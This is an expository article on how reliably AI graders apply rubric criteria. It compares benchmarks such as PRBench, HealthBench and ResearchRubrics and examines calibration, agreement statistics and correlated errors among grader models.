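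Here is how a vague criterion might become an objective one. A PRBench finance task asks how a bank can keep its liquidity coverage ratio above the regulatory minimum in a crisis. This ratio divides the bank's easily sold assets by the cash it would lose over 30 days of stress. The vague version below is invented, and the checkable one is a shortened PRBench criterion:

- **Vague:** Explains the early warning signs well.
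- **Checkable:** Gives at least three numerical early warning triggers, such as the ratio coming within 10 percentage points of the minimum.

With the vague version, one grader might accept "watch for falling bond prices" while another requires a number. The checkable version removes that disagreement, but it fails an answer with two excellent triggers and passes one with three arbitrary numbers. Aich and colleagues warn that count thresholds are easy to game unless something else checks the quality of the counted items. So a more objective criterion can improve agreement while measuring quality less well.

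With a self-contained criterion, the grader doesn't have to work out or remember the right answer. Aich and colleagues give "Totals are correct", for a task with 30 invoices, as an example of a criterion that isn't self-contained. Each grader has to add up the invoices, and they may make different mistakes. If the criterion states the totals, the graders only have to compare numbers, but if those totals are wrong, they will all agree on the wrong verdict.

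One reason to test one aspect per criterion is that each added part gives graders another chance to disagree. Suppose an answer meets every part of a criterion, and each grader independently recognizes each part 95% of the time. With one part, two graders agree $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 90.5\%$ of the time. With four parts, each grader returns "met" $0.95^4 = 81\%$ of the time, and the two agree 70% of the time.

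PRBench has criteria like this, despite its own rule against them. One in the liquidity task gives ten points if the answer states "all 4 of the following steps". It got through a pipeline that included a second expert's review and an automated check. Automated checks may often miss such problems. Aich and colleagues deliberately damaged rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the defect. It did not identify the defect in any of the 60 rubrics whose criteria required verifying facts without giving the information needed. A checker with a narrower task might do better.

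In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) recommend splitting criteria only down to the smallest *meaningful* unit, because very small criteria can give a lot of partial credit to a confident but wrong answer.

Akyürek and colleagues didn't test whether their rules improved agreement, which would have required experts and graders to judge the same answers with and without the rules. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment, in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. They tested two older graders, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, and measured agreement with human ratings by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two raters rank all the answers in the same order.

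On a test of how well models follow instructions, GPT-4o's tau was 0.536 when it gave one overall rating. When it answered a series of yes-or-no questions instead, asking them in separate calls helped a great deal, with a tau of 0.464 compared with 0.167 for a single call. The overall and yes-or-no figures use different human ratings, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they give no evidence that splitting a judgment into parts is enough to improve agreement. In essay scoring, combining examples, added context and separate calls improved GPT-4o's agreement on every criterion, though it sometimes made Llama's worse.

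### Does PRBench's higher score mean better agreement?

Akyürek and colleagues point out that their macro F1 scores are higher than HealthBench's. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) makes the same comparison for a benchmark of AI-written research reports.

GPT-4.1 was a grader in both PRBench and HealthBench. Its macro F1 was 0.802 against PRBench's experts and 0.709 against HealthBench's physicians, and a better grader can't explain the gap because the model was the same. The criteria may explain some of it, since HealthBench's physicians graded 34 general behaviors, while most PRBench criteria name particular facts or arguments for one task. Lawyers may also grade differently from physicians. Macro F1 also depends on the share of "met" verdicts, so the two scores could differ even if GPT-4.1 disagreed with the experts equally often.

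Rearranging the formula for macro F1 gives the raw agreement behind each score:

| Benchmark | Assumed share of "met" | GPT-4.1's macro F1 | Implied raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 77% | 0.709 | 79% |
| PRBench | 50% | 0.802 | 80% |
| PRBench | 77% | 0.802 | 86% |

The 77% for HealthBench is the physicians' rate of "met" verdicts, and the calculation assumes that GPT-4.1's rate was similar. Akyürek and colleagues don't report the rate for PRBench, but it was probably near 50%. No model averaged more than 0.51 on the full benchmark, so even the best earned only about half of the available points after deductions. Scores measure points rather than verdicts, so they give only a rough estimate of the rate.

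If so, GPT-4.1 disagreed with the experts on about one verdict in five in both studies. Agreement of 80% is more impressive when the verdicts are evenly split, so the two results aren't equally good. But much of the gap in macro F1 could come from the mix of verdicts, so PRBench's higher score is only weak evidence that its criteria were clearer or its experts more consistent.

### Calibrating a criterion before using it

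Mehta and colleagues, who work at the data company Surge AI, test each criterion on a grader before they use it. Their ComplexConstraints rubrics cover instruction-following tasks such as scheduling and business writing. The procedure goes like this:

1. The author drafts a criterion and grades a reference answer by hand.
2. The grader judges the same answer. If it disagrees with the author, the author checks whether the wording is ambiguous and revises it.
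3. Once they agree, the author edits the answer so that the correct verdict flips, and checks that the grader's verdict flips too.

One criterion required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the grader objected to the phrase "his heart". The author changed the criterion to specify repeated consonant sounds at the start of stressed syllables. The grader then judged both versions of the poem correctly.

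A grader that always returned "met" could pass the second step, but the flip would make it fail the third. The flip also shows that the grader responds to what the criterion is about, rather than to the general quality of the answer.

To avoid confusing the grader, PRBench words every criterion so that the grader looks for something present in the answer. *Agreement Without Alignment* describes a HealthBench criterion that would break this rule. An answer meets it only if it does *not* ask the user for more information, and the criterion spells this out in two steps, each ending "If yes, fail". Claude Haiku 4.5 returned "met" both for an answer that gave the requested information and for one that consisted entirely of questions. The second verdict was wrong, even though the explanation given with it correctly stated that the answer failed the requirement.

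Passing the flip test is fairly weak evidence that a criterion will work on new answers. A grader that makes independent mistakes 20% of the time would pass both checks on 64% of criteria, and revising and retrying after each failure would raise that share. The test also uses only two versions of one answer, while real models may fail in ways the author never thought of. If developers switch to a different grader, it may give different results on the same wording.

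The more basic problem is that one author decides the correct verdict. Another poet might say that "his heart" *is* alliteration. The revised criterion would then make the grader agree with the author and disagree with the poet, and this would count as successful calibration. A second expert reviews each rubric, and a senior reviewer settles disputes, but Mehta and colleagues don't report how often another expert independently grading the same answers would reach the author's verdicts. Without that figure, the procedure can show that a grader follows the author's reading of a criterion, but not that other experts share that reading.

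## Research reports and research plans: which criteria graders misjudge

Agreement figures for a whole benchmark don't show which criteria a grader gets wrong, but two studies from late 2025 give more detail. One tested graders on long research reports, and the other on plans for machine-learning experiments.

### Partial credit in research reports

*ResearchRubrics* contains 101 research questions with 2,593 criteria. The people who wrote them had strong science and engineering backgrounds but weren't specialists in every topic. Three AI research systems answered each question, producing 303 reports. Nine human annotators supplied the reference verdicts, and three models graded the same reports.

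Annotators and graders marked each criterion "satisfied", "partially satisfied" (half credit) or "not satisfied". *ResearchRubrics* then counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied" for a two-way comparison. The ranges below cover the three research systems.

| Grader | Macro F1, two-way | Macro F1, three-way |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.717–0.732 | 0.538–0.553 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.718–0.742 | 0.527–0.532 |
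| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.721–0.760 | 0.557–0.567 |

*ResearchRubrics* reports that the best agreement between people is at least 12 to 17 points higher, but doesn't explain how it measured this. If that figure is right, these graders fell clearly short of the annotators, unlike the better graders in PRBench.

Allowing partial credit lowers macro F1 by almost 20 points. *ResearchRubrics* concludes that partial credit "introduces ambiguity without improving discriminative power". Some of the drop probably does come from ambiguity, but much of it could come from the way macro F1 works. Here is an invented set of 100 verdicts that roughly reproduces the published scores:

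| | Reference: satisfied | Reference: partially | Reference: not satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader: satisfied** | 49 | 7 | 7 |
| **Grader: partially** | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| **Grader: not satisfied** | 5 | 4 | 15 |

The F1 scores for the three verdicts are 0.80, 0.22 and 0.60, so the three-way macro F1 is 0.54. Merging "partially" with "not satisfied" raises it to 0.74. Yet the merger removes only eight disagreements:

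| Measure | Three-way | Two-way |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 67% | 75% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Macro F1 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Macro F1 of random verdicts at the same rates | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Macro F1 falls so far because the middle verdict is rare and hard to match, but counts for a third of the three-way average. The published scores suggest that this verdict is rare. Giving half credit for partly met criteria raised the average score of Gemini's reports from 0.615 to 0.677, so those criteria accounted for about 12% of the available points, after subtracting partial penalties. For Perplexity's reports, they accounted for about 16%.

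Partial credit also makes the grader's job harder because it adds a second boundary. The grading prompt reserves "satisfied" for answers whose elements are "well-developed, and appropriately detailed", while an answer "lacking depth" is only partially satisfactory. Two careful readers can find the same paragraph and still disagree about whether it goes deep enough, though often by only one step. In a test on chatbot conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch found that a grader matched the exact label on four ordered scales 38–58% of the time, but came within one step 85–93% of the time. A language model generated the reference labels, so these figures don't measure agreement with people.

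A one-step mistake changes the score by only half the criterion's weight. In the invented table, the average error is 0.225 of a criterion's weight with partial credit and 0.25 without it. So a lower macro F1 doesn't mean that partial credit makes the scores less accurate, and dropping partial credit could make them slightly worse.

Graders can also misjudge partial credit when they have only two options. Rao and Callison-Burch gave Gemini 3 Flash five marked examples and had it grade students' answers to a college chemistry exam, using the verdicts of the course's human graders as the reference. The model agreed with the human graders on 81.0% of 819 verdicts, but on only 15.6% for one criterion, that the answer "partially explains" how potential energy relates to ionization energy. Kappa for that criterion was −0.385, well below chance.

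Rao and Callison-Burch say the model grader gave credit for partial explanations that the human graders had rejected. The exam's scoring suggests another cause. A separate criterion, worth twice as much, covers the full explanation. The highest score on this question was 7.9, which is exactly the total of all the criteria except the partial one. The human graders evidently treated the two as alternatives, so a student with the full explanation got no credit for a partial one. A grader that sees one criterion at a time can't take this into account, and a full explanation arguably does "partially explain" the relationship. Adding "but not fully" to the criterion would probably prevent some of the mismatches.

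### Which criteria in the reports caused mismatches

*ResearchRubrics* divides its criteria into six categories: explicit requirements, implicit requirements, synthesis of information, use of references, communication quality and instruction following. An implicit requirement is something a well-informed reader would expect without asking, such as coverage of side effects in an explanation of a medical treatment.

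Implicit criteria produced the most mismatches between graders and annotators, but that category is also very large. Citation quality and synthesis had slightly higher mismatch rates than the other categories.

This makes sense because the rubric spells out requirements that are only implicit in the user's question. The grader can look for "mentions side effects" just as it would if the user had asked about them. The AI system writing the report has the harder job of working out that it should include side effects.

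Citation criteria can require a reference to support the claim it accompanies, and checking that may mean opening the source. The grading prompt restricts the grader to what is explicitly in the report, so the grader can check that a citation exists and looks relevant, but not whether the cited page supports the claim. An annotator could follow the link. *ResearchRubrics* offers a different explanation, that graders struggle to judge what counts as an adequate reference or argument, and both explanations could be true.

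Synthesis criteria test whether a report draws its sources together or merely lists them. A grader may have to judge this from several sections rather than a single sentence. Length alone doesn't seem to explain the disagreement between graders and annotators. Gemini's reports averaged about 7,500 words and Perplexity's about 1,800, yet all three graders' agreement with the annotators, measured by two-way macro F1, was slightly higher on Gemini's.

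Mandatory criteria, those weighted 4 or 5 whether positive or negative, had a lower proportion of mismatches than optional ones. *ResearchRubrics* presents this as reassuring, since mistakes on these criteria move the score most. But the paper mentions adjusting for the number of criteria only for the category rates, not for this comparison, so part of the difference may reflect how many criteria are mandatory. The prompt also showed graders each criterion's weight, which could have made them more careful with important criteria or changed how strict they were.

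The chemistry exam doesn't show the same pattern. Rao and Callison-Burch inferred from the students' scores that each of its 27 criteria is worth about one or two points. Grouping their results by weight gives 78% agreement with the human graders on the eight two-point criteria and 82% on the others. That difference is too small to show that model graders are worse on important criteria, but it doesn't support the idea that they are generally better on them.

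### Choosing between two research plans

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans and asked 25 machine-learning experts to judge its plans. For each of 100 research goals taken from published papers, three experts compared a plan from the trained model with one from the same model before training, spending up to 45 minutes on each comparison.

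The experts first said which plan was better in five respects and gave each plan an overall score. They saw a rubric only after that, and then decided whether each plan met its criteria. Agreement on which plan was better is separate from agreement on whether a plan met the criteria, and the results for the two look very different.

For the preferences, the reference is the majority of the three experts. The graders were Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.

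| Which plan is better at... | Raw agreement, range across graders | Cohen's kappa, range across graders | Expert judgments favoring the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressing the requirements | 78–84% | −0.09 to 0.33 | 77% |
| Soundness | 70–81% | 0.03 to 0.32 | 73% |
| Predicted outcomes | 55–79% | −0.05 to 0.41 | 73% |
| Feasibility | 63–73% | 0.16 to 0.23 | 36% |
| Being clear to execute | 50–66% | 0.09 to 0.33 | 44% |

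Goel and colleagues say that agreement is higher for more objective questions, such as whether a plan addresses the requirements, than for subjective ones, such as whether it is clear to execute. The raw agreement rates support this, since GPT-5 agreed with the experts 84% of the time on requirements and 66% of the time on clarity, but kappa was 0.33 for both.

The raw agreement figures differ because the experts usually favored the trained model's plan on requirements but were nearly evenly split on clarity. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the experts 78% of the time on requirements, with a kappa slightly below zero, and 64% of the time on clarity, with a kappa of 0.22.

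Each kappa comes from at most 100 comparisons. For the overall preference, the margin of error on each grader's kappa was about 0.2, so we can't tell from the table which question graders handle best. The table does show that 78–84% agreement on requirements is weak evidence that graders judge objective questions well.

The experts' majority is also an unreliable reference. All three experts preferred the same plan for only 33 goals, and for 31 of those they preferred the trained model's plan. If each expert had independently picked the trained model's plan 70% of the time, its overall share, they would have been unanimous on about 37 goals. This doesn't prove that they agreed only by chance, because some experts may have given both plans the same score, which would reduce unanimity. The majority probably carries some information, since GPT-5's kappa for the overall preference was 0.44.

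### Marking the same plans against a rubric

In the second job, the experts marked both plans against ten criteria for each goal. A language model had written these criteria from the original paper, but the experts rated 84% of them as necessary for a good plan. The reference was again the experts' majority verdict.

The graders found 89–98% of the violations that the experts found, but agreed with only 22–49% of the experts' judgments that a plan met a criterion.

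The next table shows the results for the trained model's plans. The last two columns are calculated from the published agreement rates, which imply that the experts, by majority vote, marked about 84% of the criteria as met.

| Grader | Experts' "not met" verdicts it confirmed | Experts' "met" verdicts it confirmed | Criteria it marked as met | Its "not met" verdicts that experts shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
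| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 34% | 29% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 46% | 40% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 29% | 25% | 20% |

GPT-5 marked three-quarters of all the criteria "not met", so it was bound to catch most of the violations that experts found, and it caught 95% of them. Experts agreed with only about one in five of its "not met" verdicts. The three graders' raw agreement with experts was between 40% and 53%, far below the 84% that a program would get by always answering "met".

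The graders were much stricter than the experts, but all of them passed a larger share of the criteria that experts passed than of those that experts failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, passed 46% of the first group and only 11% of the second.

It's less clear that they set it too high. For each criterion, Goel and colleagues had the graders check whether the relevant part of the plan handled every part of the criterion, gave specific details, had no overlooked flaws, justified its choices, avoided unnecessary cost, raised no ethical problems and fit the rest of the plan. Violating any one of these seven guidelines was enough for "not met", so every criterion became a compound one.

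The experts had nearly the same guidelines as the graders and explicit instructions to be strict, but Goel and colleagues found that they were generally lenient, passing a criterion if the plan addressed it at all, even imperfectly. The graders seem to have failed a criterion if they found any flaw in how the plan addressed it. Many of the extra violations they reported may have been correct under the written instructions, or they may have been trivial complaints that an experienced researcher would rightly ignore. To find out, someone would have to show the experts the graders' specific objections and ask which ones are valid.

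Even if the graders are strict here, they may not be strict elsewhere. Without the seven guidelines, the same models might pass far more.

### Are graders better at facts?

People often expect graders to be reliable on factual criteria and unreliable on subjective ones. The chemistry exam is a problem for this view. Every criterion there concerns the content of a scientific explanation, yet agreement with the human graders varied enormously:

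| Criterion | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The fifth electron feels a higher core charge | 96.9% | 0.93 |
| Nitrogen is hybridized | 96.6% | 0.91 |
| Less repulsion means lower potential energy | 65.6% | 0.36 |
| Whole-number ratios imply indivisible units | 58.6% | 0.03 |

Each row covers only about 30 students, so the exact kappas are uncertain, but the spread is too large to dismiss. A student can meet either criterion in the top half of the table with one plain statement. The others require connecting two ideas, and a grader has to decide whether loosely worded sentences make the connection.

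Evidence from instruction following supports the same conclusion. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of Qwen3-235B, gpt-oss-120b, GPT-4o and o3-mini on 13 types of criteria. The table shows seven of these types, with averages over the four graders.

| Type of criterion | Example | Average accuracy | Range across graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | The list runs from oldest to newest | 81% | 61–95% |
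| Style and tone | The script keeps a friendly tone | 81% | 79–87% |
| Excluded content | The text never uses the letter "e" | 81% | 71–88% |
| Included content | The itinerary gives a length of stay for each destination | 79% | 72–87% |
| Format | The text is a travel video script | 78% | 67–86% |
| Role | The answer sounds like a painfully shy 11-year-old | 76% | 71–82% |
| Task completion | The answer replaces every instance of a phrase | 75% | 66–87% |

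Tone ties for the highest accuracy in the table, and task completion has the lowest. This is the opposite of what we would expect if graders were good at facts and bad at matters of taste. The differences between criterion types are also small compared with the differences between graders.

The reference verdicts here come mostly from other models. Pan and colleagues started with cases on which four models disagreed, asked the same models to reconsider each criterion separately, and accepted the verdict if all four now agreed. Otherwise, two further models judged the case, and Pan and colleagues discarded it if those two disagreed. Human annotators checked 160 of the final verdicts and agreed with 85%, so some of the graders' apparent errors may be errors in the reference. The accuracies also describe contested cases rather than typical ones.

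#### Visible evidence as an alternative

A better explanation may be that graders do well when the answer itself contains the evidence they need and the criterion says what to look for. Graders can judge tone from the answer, even though it's subjective, because every sentence displays it. The answer may not be enough to judge the factual question of whether a citation supports a claim, because the evidence is on another web page. The chemistry criterion for partial explanations fails because graders could see the student's explanation but not the rule for when to give credit.

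This also fits the disagreements among the graders of research plans. On machine-learning goals, pairs of models had a kappa of 0.57 to 0.59 on whether a plan handled everything in a criterion, but only 0.25 to 0.28 on whether it had overlooked flaws and 0.20 to 0.25 on whether it was cost-efficient. A grader can point to the passage that handles a requirement, but to find an overlooked flaw it has to identify something the plan doesn't mention, and to judge cost-efficiency it has to come up with a simpler plan for comparison.

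Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar gap when they compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 3 Flash on AI-written research reports. The two graders disagreed on 27.9% of criteria about critical analysis, but on only 14–15% of criteria about listing items or going into depth. However, both studies used another model as the reference, not an expert.

*ResearchRubrics* tested how changes to the criteria affect a grader's agreement with human judgments. Adding short examples, such as the name of a relevant study or policy, gave the grader something specific to search for and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's two-way macro F1 by 1 to 3 points. But when a language model rewrote the criteria to make them more detailed, macro F1 fell by about 20 points, to between 0.51 and 0.56, which is little better than guessing.

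The rewrite instructions probably explain much of this. They specified about 100 words per criterion, with more facts for the answer to cover and any information that seemed to be missing. A criterion that began as "cites a relevant study" could easily gain requirements that the annotators had never applied. So a more detailed criterion helps the grader only if the details match the standard the annotators used.

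Visible evidence can't fully explain the results, though. The order of a list is completely visible, but GPT-4o judged order correctly only 61% of the time, compared with 95% for gpt-oss-120b. GPT-4o apparently failed to compare the dates correctly. Graders also did at least as well on excluded content as on included content, even though confirming that something is absent means checking the entire answer.

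"Visible" is also easier to apply after seeing the results than before. Someone could argue that synthesis is visible because the whole report is on the page, or that tone isn't because readers perceive it differently. A fair test would have people label each criterion in advance, once for whether it's factual and once for whether a single passage could settle it. Experts and graders would then mark the same answers, and kappa for each group of criteria would show which label better predicts where they disagree.

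## A test on nine sets of human labels: whether graders make the same errors

If a grader misjudges certain criteria, adding a second one helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (autumn 2026), Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether graders make the same mistakes, using 5,003 pairs of one answer and one criterion.

The pairs come from nine sets that people had already labeled. HealthBench (406 pairs) and the chemistry exam from the previous section (819 pairs) use met/not-met criteria. The other seven sets mostly use graded levels, such as 1 to 5 for the grammar of an essay. Only some of the labels come from domain experts. Physicians labeled the HealthBench answers and teaching assistants labeled the exam, but trained essay raters, crowd workers, dialogue researchers and other annotators labeled the rest.

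Three of the graders were language models from their vendors' cheaper tiers: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The other two, Jev (from the company TypeSafe) and Perplexity's Decider, are "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. Jev graded all nine sets in 29 seconds for about six cents, while Gemini took about 16 minutes and cost 325 times as much. Because the two kinds of grader work so differently, they might make different errors.

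Here are the results on HealthBench, with the physicians' majority as the reference:

| Grader | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Physicians' "met" verdicts it confirmed | Physicians' "not met" verdicts it confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 79.6% | 0.59 | 81% | 78% |
| Jev | 77.3% | 0.54 | 85% | 69% |
| DeepSeek | 76.4% | 0.53 | 77% | 76% |
| Luna | 70.4% | 0.42 | 60% | 83% |

The Decider scored between 71.9% and 79.6%, depending on the form of the question. By design, the sample includes many answers that failed their criteria, so always answering "met" would match the physicians only 54% of the time, compared with 85% in Ren's data.

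### How often graders are wrong together

The published counts show how far Jev's errors overlap with Gemini's on the HealthBench pairs:

| | Gemini right | Gemini wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Jev right** | 281 | 33 |
| **Jev wrong** | 42 | 50 |

Jev was wrong on 92 of the 406 pairs and Gemini on 83. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about $92 \times 83/406 = 19$ pairs, but both were wrong on 50, so their errors are correlated. Some criteria are harder than others, which explains part of the overlap but not all of it. Rao and Callison-Burch calculated that the language models would repeat 27.5% of Jev's errors if only the criterion and the correct verdict mattered. The models actually repeated 55.8%.

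The measure of agreement on the seven graded sets was quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalizes a disagreement by the square of the number of levels between the two grades. The table gives averages for Jev and the three language models.

| | Learner essays | Single chatbot turns | Whole chatbot dialogues | Assistant answers | Long explanations | Replies using a fact | Replies using a persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
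| **Graders with one another** | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| **Graders with human labels** | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

On every set, the graders agreed more with one another than with people, but that alone doesn't prove that they share errors. Suppose that a grader's levels correlate with the correct levels at $r$, that the human labels correlate with the correct levels at $h$, and that all errors are independent. Two graders then correlate at $r^2$, and a grader correlates with the human labels at $rh$. So graders can agree more with one another than with people without sharing errors, but only if $r > h$, meaning that the graders' levels are closer to the correct levels than the human labels are.

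This could be true of some crowd-labeled sets, but it's a poor explanation for the essays, where the graders were much harsher than the trained raters. Jev chose the same level as the human label only 13.4% of the time, and 99.5% of its misses were too low. Moving all of Jev's grades up one level would raise the match to 50.4%, close to the 51.4% match between the two human raters. The three language models also graded too low.

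### Jev's most confident errors

To separate shared errors from shared harshness, Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 wrong answers that Jev was most confident in from each of the seven graded sets, 84 in all. The three language models had graded the same pairs, giving 252 grades to compare with Jev's. Of these, 242 (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong answer.

Two harsh graders will often choose the same low level even if their errors are independent. So for each error, the paper checks how often the language model gave that wrong answer on other pairs with the same criterion and the same human label. By this measure, independent errors would have produced 50.3% repeats.

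The 96.0% comes from an extreme sample. When Jev is very confident, the criterion probably seems to point clearly to one level, so other graders reading the same text are likely to choose that level too. Across all of Jev's errors on these sets, the language models repeated between 58% and 68%, when 27% to 54% was expected. On the essays, the repeat rate was only 9 percentage points above the expected rate, because the graders' harshness accounts for most of the repeats.

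Some of these "errors" may also be matters of opinion. In the sets that record several ratings per pair, raters disagreed among themselves on 62 of the 72 confident errors. HealthBench provides more convincing evidence of shared errors. The physicians were unanimous on 11 of the 12 confident errors sampled there, and the language models repeated Jev's wrong verdict 32 times out of 36, when about 10 repeats would be expected. The sample is small, but disagreement among the physicians can't easily explain the result.

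More expensive graders didn't help much. Rao and Callison-Burch reran the test with a higher-priced model from each of the three vendors, and these models repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors. The problem isn't unique to Jev, since the original language models also repeated 86.5% of the Decider's most confident errors, against an expected 47.9%.

### Why a vote or a second opinion gains little

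If three graders are each right with probability $p$ and err independently, their majority is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.75$ this is 84%. With the actual HealthBench accuracies of Luna, Gemini and DeepSeek, the same calculation gives 85.0%, but their majority matched the physicians on only 77.4% of verdicts, slightly less than Gemini alone. On the exam, the predicted figure was 87.3% and the actual figure was 78.2%. The three models' combined verdict did not beat the most accurate single grader in any of the nine sets, though that comparison slightly favors the single grader because it was chosen using the same data.

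A standard formula converts the correlation between errors into an effective number of independent votes. With $k$ graders whose errors have an average correlation $\phi$,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\phi}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority of 100 human annotators as the reference. The average correlation among the models was 0.391, which gives $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) = 2.2$ effective votes. Adding more graders with the same correlation could never raise this above $1/0.391 = 2.6$. The task isn't rubric grading, but the consequences for voting are the same. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%, while independent voting would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

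Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower error correlation of 0.21 among ten graders, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent graders. The correlation was higher among the most accurate frontier models, even those from different companies, so choosing more accurate graders may not produce a better panel. In up to 28% of their benchmark comparisons, one system appeared significantly better only because the analysis treated the graders' errors as independent.

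A panel may still be worth having for other reasons, such as diluting one model's leniency toward its own answers.

Passing doubtful cases to a second grader runs into the same problem. In this arrangement, called a cascade, Jev grades everything, keeps the verdicts it is confident in and passes the rest to Gemini. The cascade and Gemini give identical verdicts on the passed cases, so any difference between them has to come from the cases that Jev kept:

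$$a_{\text{cascade}} - a_{\text{Gemini}} = s\,(a_{\text{Jev}} - a_{\text{Gemini}}^{\text{kept}})$$

Here $s$ is the share of cases kept, and the two accuracies on the right are for those cases only. Gemini's advantage on the difficult cases doesn't matter, since Gemini alone would have got those right too.

On HealthBench, the best version of this cascade kept Jev's verdicts on 270 of the 406 pairs. Only Jev was right on 18 of those pairs and only Gemini on 10, so the cascade gained eight correct verdicts, or 2.0 percentage points. This overstates the gain because Rao and Callison-Burch chose the confidence threshold using the answers. When they chose it on half of the data and tested it on the other half, the gain was 1.5 points. That was the largest gain on any of the nine sets, and on six of them the cascade did worse than the best single grader.

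The cascade is still a good way to save money. On HealthBench, one version came within half a point of Gemini's accuracy for 16% of the cost.

### Why they might share errors

Rao and Callison-Burch suggest several causes and say that their data can't tell them apart.

One explanation is that the human raters followed conventions that the criteria don't mention. The essay raters had trained on writing by English learners in grades 8 to 12, so they knew how many mistakes "some errors in grammar" means for that group. A grader has only the criterion's wording, which also describes the top level as "native-like facility" and could lead it to apply a harsher standard.

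The two sets of chatbot replies use the same criterion for how engaging a reply is, but the graders were 0.73 to 1.03 levels too low on one set and no more than 0.31 too low on the other. Since the wording is identical, it can't explain the difference. The difference may come from the human raters, who gave the top level in 59% of ratings on the first set and 35% on the second, perhaps because they judged each reply against the others they had seen.

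Graders might also give top levels less often than humans do. In the human labels, 36.3% of the essay grades were level 4 or 5, compared with at most 4.2% for Jev and each of the three language models. But on some assistant answers, all four gave the top level for coherence when the human label was one level lower.

Shared training is a third possibility. The vendors don't disclose what most of these models were trained on, but one known link is that the Decider's training code uses labels from GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model in the same family as Luna.

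In some cases the graders may have read the criterion correctly. One criterion asks whether a reply makes good use of a given fact. 18 pairs had no fact, but the human label was "met" for all of them. Jev returned "not met" on 16 of these, and many of the language models' verdicts were also "not met". In another set, two of three raters called an answer "entirely accurate" although it claimed that an SD card doesn't need power. All the graders marked it down. The study counts these as shared errors because they differ from the human label, but making fewer of them probably wouldn't make a grader better.

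The Decider's result is evidence against the idea that missing conventions make graders harsh. It used the same essay criteria, also without examples, and one form of it matched the human labels 51.0% of the time, almost as often as the raters matched each other. Nothing in its published list of training sources explains this. A more direct test would give the criteria to untrained people, or give the graders sample essays for each level. If untrained people were just as harsh, the missing conventions would be the likely cause.

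#### Graded levels and met/not-met criteria

The graders were all harsh only when assigning graded levels. On HealthBench, Luna returned "met" 14 percentage points less often than the physicians, Gemini about equally often, and Jev 6 points more often. On the exam, Gemini was strict and the others were lenient. The graders' harshness on the essays is therefore no reason to expect them to be strict on met/not-met criteria.

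Rao and Callison-Burch's finding that graders agree more with one another than with people also covers only graded levels. But something similar seems to happen with met/not-met criteria. Two verdicts on such a criterion differ only when one is right and the other wrong, so the published error counts also show how often graders agree. On the exam, Jev agreed with each language model on 83% to 87% of verdicts, while none of the four matched the teaching assistants on more than 80.1%. On HealthBench, Jev agreed with Gemini and DeepSeek about 82% of the time, more than any of the three agreed with the physicians, but it agreed with Luna only 71% of the time.

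The repeated errors and the small gains from voting occur with both kinds of criteria.

### Clarifying criteria without human labels

If graders disagree because a criterion is ambiguous, rewriting it should help. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (October 2026), Han and Kim tested whether this works without any human labels.

They used three sets: news summaries rated by experts, HealthBench answers labeled by physicians, and chatbot replies rated by annotators. The procedure went like this:

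1. A model split each rubric into smaller criteria. HealthBench's 34 criteria stayed as they were.
2. Five graders (three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) judged a fifth of the material, which showed where they disagreed most.
3. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the most contested criteria, 23 in total, after seeing the disputed answers and the graders' reasons.
4. The five graders then scored the remaining material with the old and new rubrics.

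As a control, Han and Kim had the same model rewrite 23 criteria chosen at random from those not selected. The control matters because almost any rewrite might improve agreement a little, for instance by adding examples. They also fixed their hypotheses and tests before scoring began.

| Set | Change in agreement among graders | 95% interval | Change in agreement with people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
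| News summaries | +0.069 | 0.046 to 0.092 | −0.007 | −0.037 to 0.021 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | −0.031 to 0.007 | −0.023 | −0.043 to −0.003 |
| Chatbot replies | +0.027 | 0.007 to 0.047 | +0.005 | −0.011 to 0.023 |

Agreement among graders is measured with Krippendorff's alpha on every set. Agreement with people is measured with Kendall's tau for the summaries, macro F1 for HealthBench and a rank correlation for the replies, so the sizes of changes in that agreement aren't comparable across sets.

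On the summaries, rewriting the contested criteria clearly raised the graders' agreement with one another, from an alpha of 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting randomly chosen criteria had almost no effect, so the gain came from choosing the contested ones. Agreement with the experts didn't detectably change, but the interval is consistent with a small improvement or a somewhat larger decline.

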